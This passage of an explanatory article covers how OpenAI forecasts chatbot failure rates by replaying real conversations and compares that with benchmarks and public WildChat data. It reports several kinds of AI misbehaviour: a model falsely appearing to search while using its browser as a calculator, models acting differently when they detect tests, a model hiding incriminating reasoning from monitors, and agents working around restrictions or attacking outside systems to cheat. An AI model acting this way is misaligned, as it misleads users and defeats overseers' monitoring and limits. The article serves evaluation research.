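| Extremism | 100% | 92.5% | 96.2% |
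| Hate and harassment | 94.3% | 100% | 98.2% |
| Self-harm | 98.7% | 91.7% | 94.5% |
| Gore | 83.1% | 80.0% | 70.8% |
| Sexual content | 93.3% | 94.4% | 94.8% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 96.6% | 93.8% | 97.3% |

OpenAI warns that these error rates don't represent average traffic. Williams and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 failed 16.9% of the gore test but produced such content in 13.7 of every 100,000 replies to users, a rate about 1,200 times lower. For sexual content, the rate in production was about 60 times lower than in the test. GPT-5.4 made no errors on non-violent wrongdoing in the test, but it gave forbidden help of this kind in 11.4 of every 100,000 replies to users.

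A model that scores higher handles this set of hard conversations better, but users won't necessarily see fewer failures. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the failure rate for sexual content fell from 6.6% to 3.9% in the test but rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 replies in production.

Some score changes are also very small in absolute terms. The published gore scores are all consistent with a set of 65 conversations, and the extremism scores with a set of 53. If those are the real sizes, Sol failed six more gore conversations and two fewer extremism conversations than GPT-5.5.

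The test can also be flawed. In an earlier card, GPT-5.5 scored 86.8% on hate, and OpenAI traced the low score to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. By July, OpenAI had merged the hate and harassment tests, and a more recent version of GPT-5.5 scored 100%. Because OpenAI chose cases that older models got wrong, a newer model may score better partly by chance, as with the mental health tests of October 2025.

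### Replaying ordinary conversations

For Deployment Simulation, the researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations. They delete everything after each chosen message, including the old model's reply, and have the candidate model write a new reply. Unlike Meituan, which cuts a conversation at its first failure, OpenAI chooses where to cut regardless of whether anything went wrong.

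A model searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI hasn't seen before. The researchers then write fixed instructions for each kind they want to track, and a grader model uses them to count failures. These counts serve as forecasts. After the release, the researchers check the forecasts by running the same graders on the new model's real conversations.

OpenAI picks the messages at random, so the test can include failures that the flags miss. The grader still has to detect each failure.

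Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 involved GPT-5.4, while GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 accounted for about 200,000 each. The researchers used only the reasoning versions of these models and left out business accounts, the API, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had opted out of training. The test therefore misses some of the same failures that privacy rules keep out of the training data.

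Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to detect that it is being tested, which matters because models may behave unusually well when they detect a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with nearly 100% of examples from conventional tests. Replay has less of an advantage over the Production Benchmarks, which also come from real traffic.

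### Forecasts and results

The main experiment covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. The table shows some of the better and worse forecasts, which the researchers made by having GPT-5.4 answer messages that users had sent to GPT-5.2. All figures are failures per 100,000 replies.

| Type of failure | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
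| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| False claims about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across the models studied, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If 10 replies in 100,000 were bad, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. But the last forecast in the table was too low by a factor of 21. OpenAI would also have expected encouragement of emotional reliance to fall slightly, when in fact the rate rose by a factor of 2.5.

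Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would stay the same. But the forecasts were closer in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most need to know about these changes, though they can't tell in advance which categories will have them.

Deployment Simulation also beat the Production Benchmarks at predicting whether a failure would become more or less common. In the 13 cases where the rate of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it got the direction right in 12 and the benchmarks in 7. Three of the benchmarks' six misses concerned extremism, where every model up to GPT-5.4 had a perfect score, so the benchmarks predicted no change. Without those three cases, Deployment Simulation would have been right in 9 of 10 and the benchmarks in 7 of 10.

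The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March, before GPT-5.4's release. They revised them on 20 April, after improving the simulation, and looked at the results the next day. They therefore made the revised forecasts without knowing the outcome, but too late for OpenAI to use them in deciding on the release. After seeing the results, the researchers corrected two mistakes in the figures they were comparing the forecasts with, and both corrections made the simulation look worse. It still estimated rates better than the benchmarks did, but the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047), and Williams and colleagues caution against treating it as confirmation.

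### Why some forecasts failed

A forecast can go wrong because users change what they ask, or because the replay doesn't match the real product. To separate the two causes, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own users again and compared the results with its original replies. Most of the largest errors remained even with the same messages. With a perfect replay, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of only about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a technical difference, since fixed, between their system and the one that serves ChatGPT.

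In the July card, OpenAI reports that replays of GPT-5.5 matched its real failure rates to within a median factor of 1.2. But the simulation had changed so much that OpenAI could no longer fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5. The close match is encouraging, but it doesn't test whether the improved method can predict a new model's behaviour.

The new method predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce 40% more forbidden sexual content than GPT-5.5, although Sol had scored slightly higher on the benchmark for such content. It also predicted about 40% fewer bad replies on mental health and no significant change in gore, the category where the benchmark score had dropped most. OpenAI used a lenient significance threshold that about one comparison in ten would pass by chance, so one of the two predicted changes could be noise.

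The commentator thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, welcomed the greater attention to real traffic, arguing that it matters little if someone can trick a model into hateful statements that it rarely makes in practice. That is reasonable for hateful statements, but even one reply that helped someone build a weapon could do enormous harm.

### A new failure that users would hardly notice

The failure with the worst forecast was also the only new kind of misalignment that OpenAI found in this period. GPT-5.1 had learned to use its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. A user who got the right answer would have no reason to complain, and a classifier for harmful content wouldn't be designed to detect it.

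GPT-5's conversations contained no examples of the new behaviour for reviewers to find. When the researchers had GPT-5.1 answer messages from those conversations, their automated search detected the behaviour. They ran this test after GPT-5.1's release, when they already knew about the problem. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that detecting one fairly common failure is limited evidence that the search would catch others. The search also looked only for new kinds of misaligned behaviour, such as deception, and not for new kinds of harmful content.

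The simulation was therefore more useful for discovering this failure than for predicting how often it would occur. A developer can start investigating a problem after finding a few examples, even if its estimate of the rate is badly wrong.

### How many conversations a rare failure requires

If a failure occurs in a fraction *p* of conversations, a developer should expect to find *k* cases in

*N* = *k* / *p*

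randomly chosen conversations. To expect ten cases of a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, it would need 10 × 100,000 = 1,000,000 conversations, with one reply tested in each.

Even then, fewer than ten cases would turn up about 46% of the time. Ten is the number that Williams and colleagues assume their search needs to be sure of noticing a new kind of failure, and a 95% chance of getting at least that many would require about 1.6 million conversations. In the 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, a 1-in-100,000 failure would occur seven times on average and would have only about a 17% chance of occurring ten or more times. Their conclusion that GPT-5.4 introduced no new misalignment therefore applies only to failures more common than about 1 in 35,000.

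OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure failures rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations where failures are likely and then correcting for the uneven sampling, a form of the reweighting discussed earlier. This wouldn't help with a danger that arises only from a new ability, because users of the old model had no reason to ask for something it couldn't do. OpenAI therefore continues to use red-teaming and targeted tests for rare, severe harms.

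Reading a million conversations at two minutes each would take one person about 16 years of full-time work, so a model has to do the grading. Even if the grader wrongly marked just 1 safe reply in 100,000 as a failure, about half of the roughly 20 cases it marked in the example would be false alarms.

Checking the forecasts after release wouldn't reveal such errors, because OpenAI uses the same graders both times. If a grader missed half of all dangerous medical advice, the forecast and the later measurement would both be too low but could still match.

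### WildChat as a public substitute

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private traffic. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether they could use the public WildChat logs instead. They had newer models write the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the failure rates with those in ChatGPT.

The WildChat estimates for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were within about a factor of three of the real rates on average, which is surprisingly good for chats from 2023 and 2024. But the range that covered 95% of estimates extended to a factor of about 11. If the true rate was 20 in 100,000, an estimate could be as low as 2 or as high as 220. Williams and colleagues found that estimates from recent ChatGPT conversations were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, compared with 2.44 for WildChat. When they used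 WildChat to predict which of two models would have fewer failures of a given kind, they were right 63.9% of the time.

Simulations using WildChat also reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to that in real traffic. An outside auditor might therefore have found the problem without access to private chats.

WildChat works less well for tasks in which a model uses tools. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors in the six categories most connected with tool use were about 37 times as large as in the others. This is hard to reconcile with an overall average of about three, unless the two calculations treat rates near zero differently. It still suggests that auditors shouldn't rely on WildChat for such tasks.

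Auditors can also use the method to compare companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and used GPT-5.4 to judge the replies. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented conversations, and their order was almost the same in both. GPT-5.4 might favour other OpenAI models because their policies are similar. A second judge gave nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

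### Replaying work with tools

A model that edits files or sends messages is harder to test by replay. The files may have changed since the original conversation, and an unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees. When the imitating model had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of past tool responses, its imitation was realistic enough that a model asked to tell it from the original was right only about half the time.

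OpenAI later used more than 54,000 such tasks to test GPT-6 Astra, which received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the graders relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely to reveal incriminating information in that reasoning. Part of the drop in flags could therefore be due to misbehaviour that the graders missed.

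### Failures that existing tests missed

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model designed to work alone for hours or days. It had passed OpenAI's existing checks, and a limited group inside the company was using it under monitoring. Earlier models usually stopped when they reached a technical restriction, but this one sometimes kept looking for a way around it and did things nobody had authorised. In some cases, each step looked acceptable on its own, but no one would have approved the result.

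OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so it trained the new model to remember them better. It added a monitor that follows the whole task and can stop it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and saw no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks before the report.

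The failures in this case came from monitored use by employees, not from a random sample. OpenAI reports that improving the model's results on the new tests also made it safer in actual use, but gives no figures. The replay is weaker evidence, because OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to similar failures.

After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI built a new test that gives a model the chance to cheat by attacking systems outside its task. In training Astra, OpenAI penalised cheating in other tasks but didn't build exercises to match this test. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, mounted a substantial attack in 55.4% of the hardest cases, while Astra never did. Because this test was more separate from training, the result is better evidence that Astra had learned something general. OpenAI warns that it doesn't establish how Astra would behave in other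 situations.

### Whether sampled failures become training data

Williams and colleagues use the failures they find in random samples to discover problems and estimate how common those problems are. OpenAI adds that the results have revealed blind spots in its other tests and informed "mitigations and deployment decisions". Mitigations could include training, but none of OpenAI's documents on Deployment Simulation describes training a model on these failures or mentions anyone writing replacement replies.

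Meta and Meituan came closer, because both also examined some unflagged conversations when they built their training data.

OpenAI would have enough material to do something similar. At GPT-5.4's measured rates, 700,000 replies would contain about 2,200 instances of forbidden content, slightly more than the 2,000 examples in the largest safety set that Bianchi and colleagues used. About 770 of these would involve sexual content, but only about 30 would involve extremism, so examples of the rarest categories would still have to come from other sources.

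Once a developer has trained the new model on these conversations, they are no longer a fair test of it. To use the sample for both training and testing, the developer would have to split it at random before anyone looks for failures, write replacement replies for one part, and keep the other for testing. The developer should also keep each user's conversations in the same part, or the model could be tested on a request very similar to one it was trained on.
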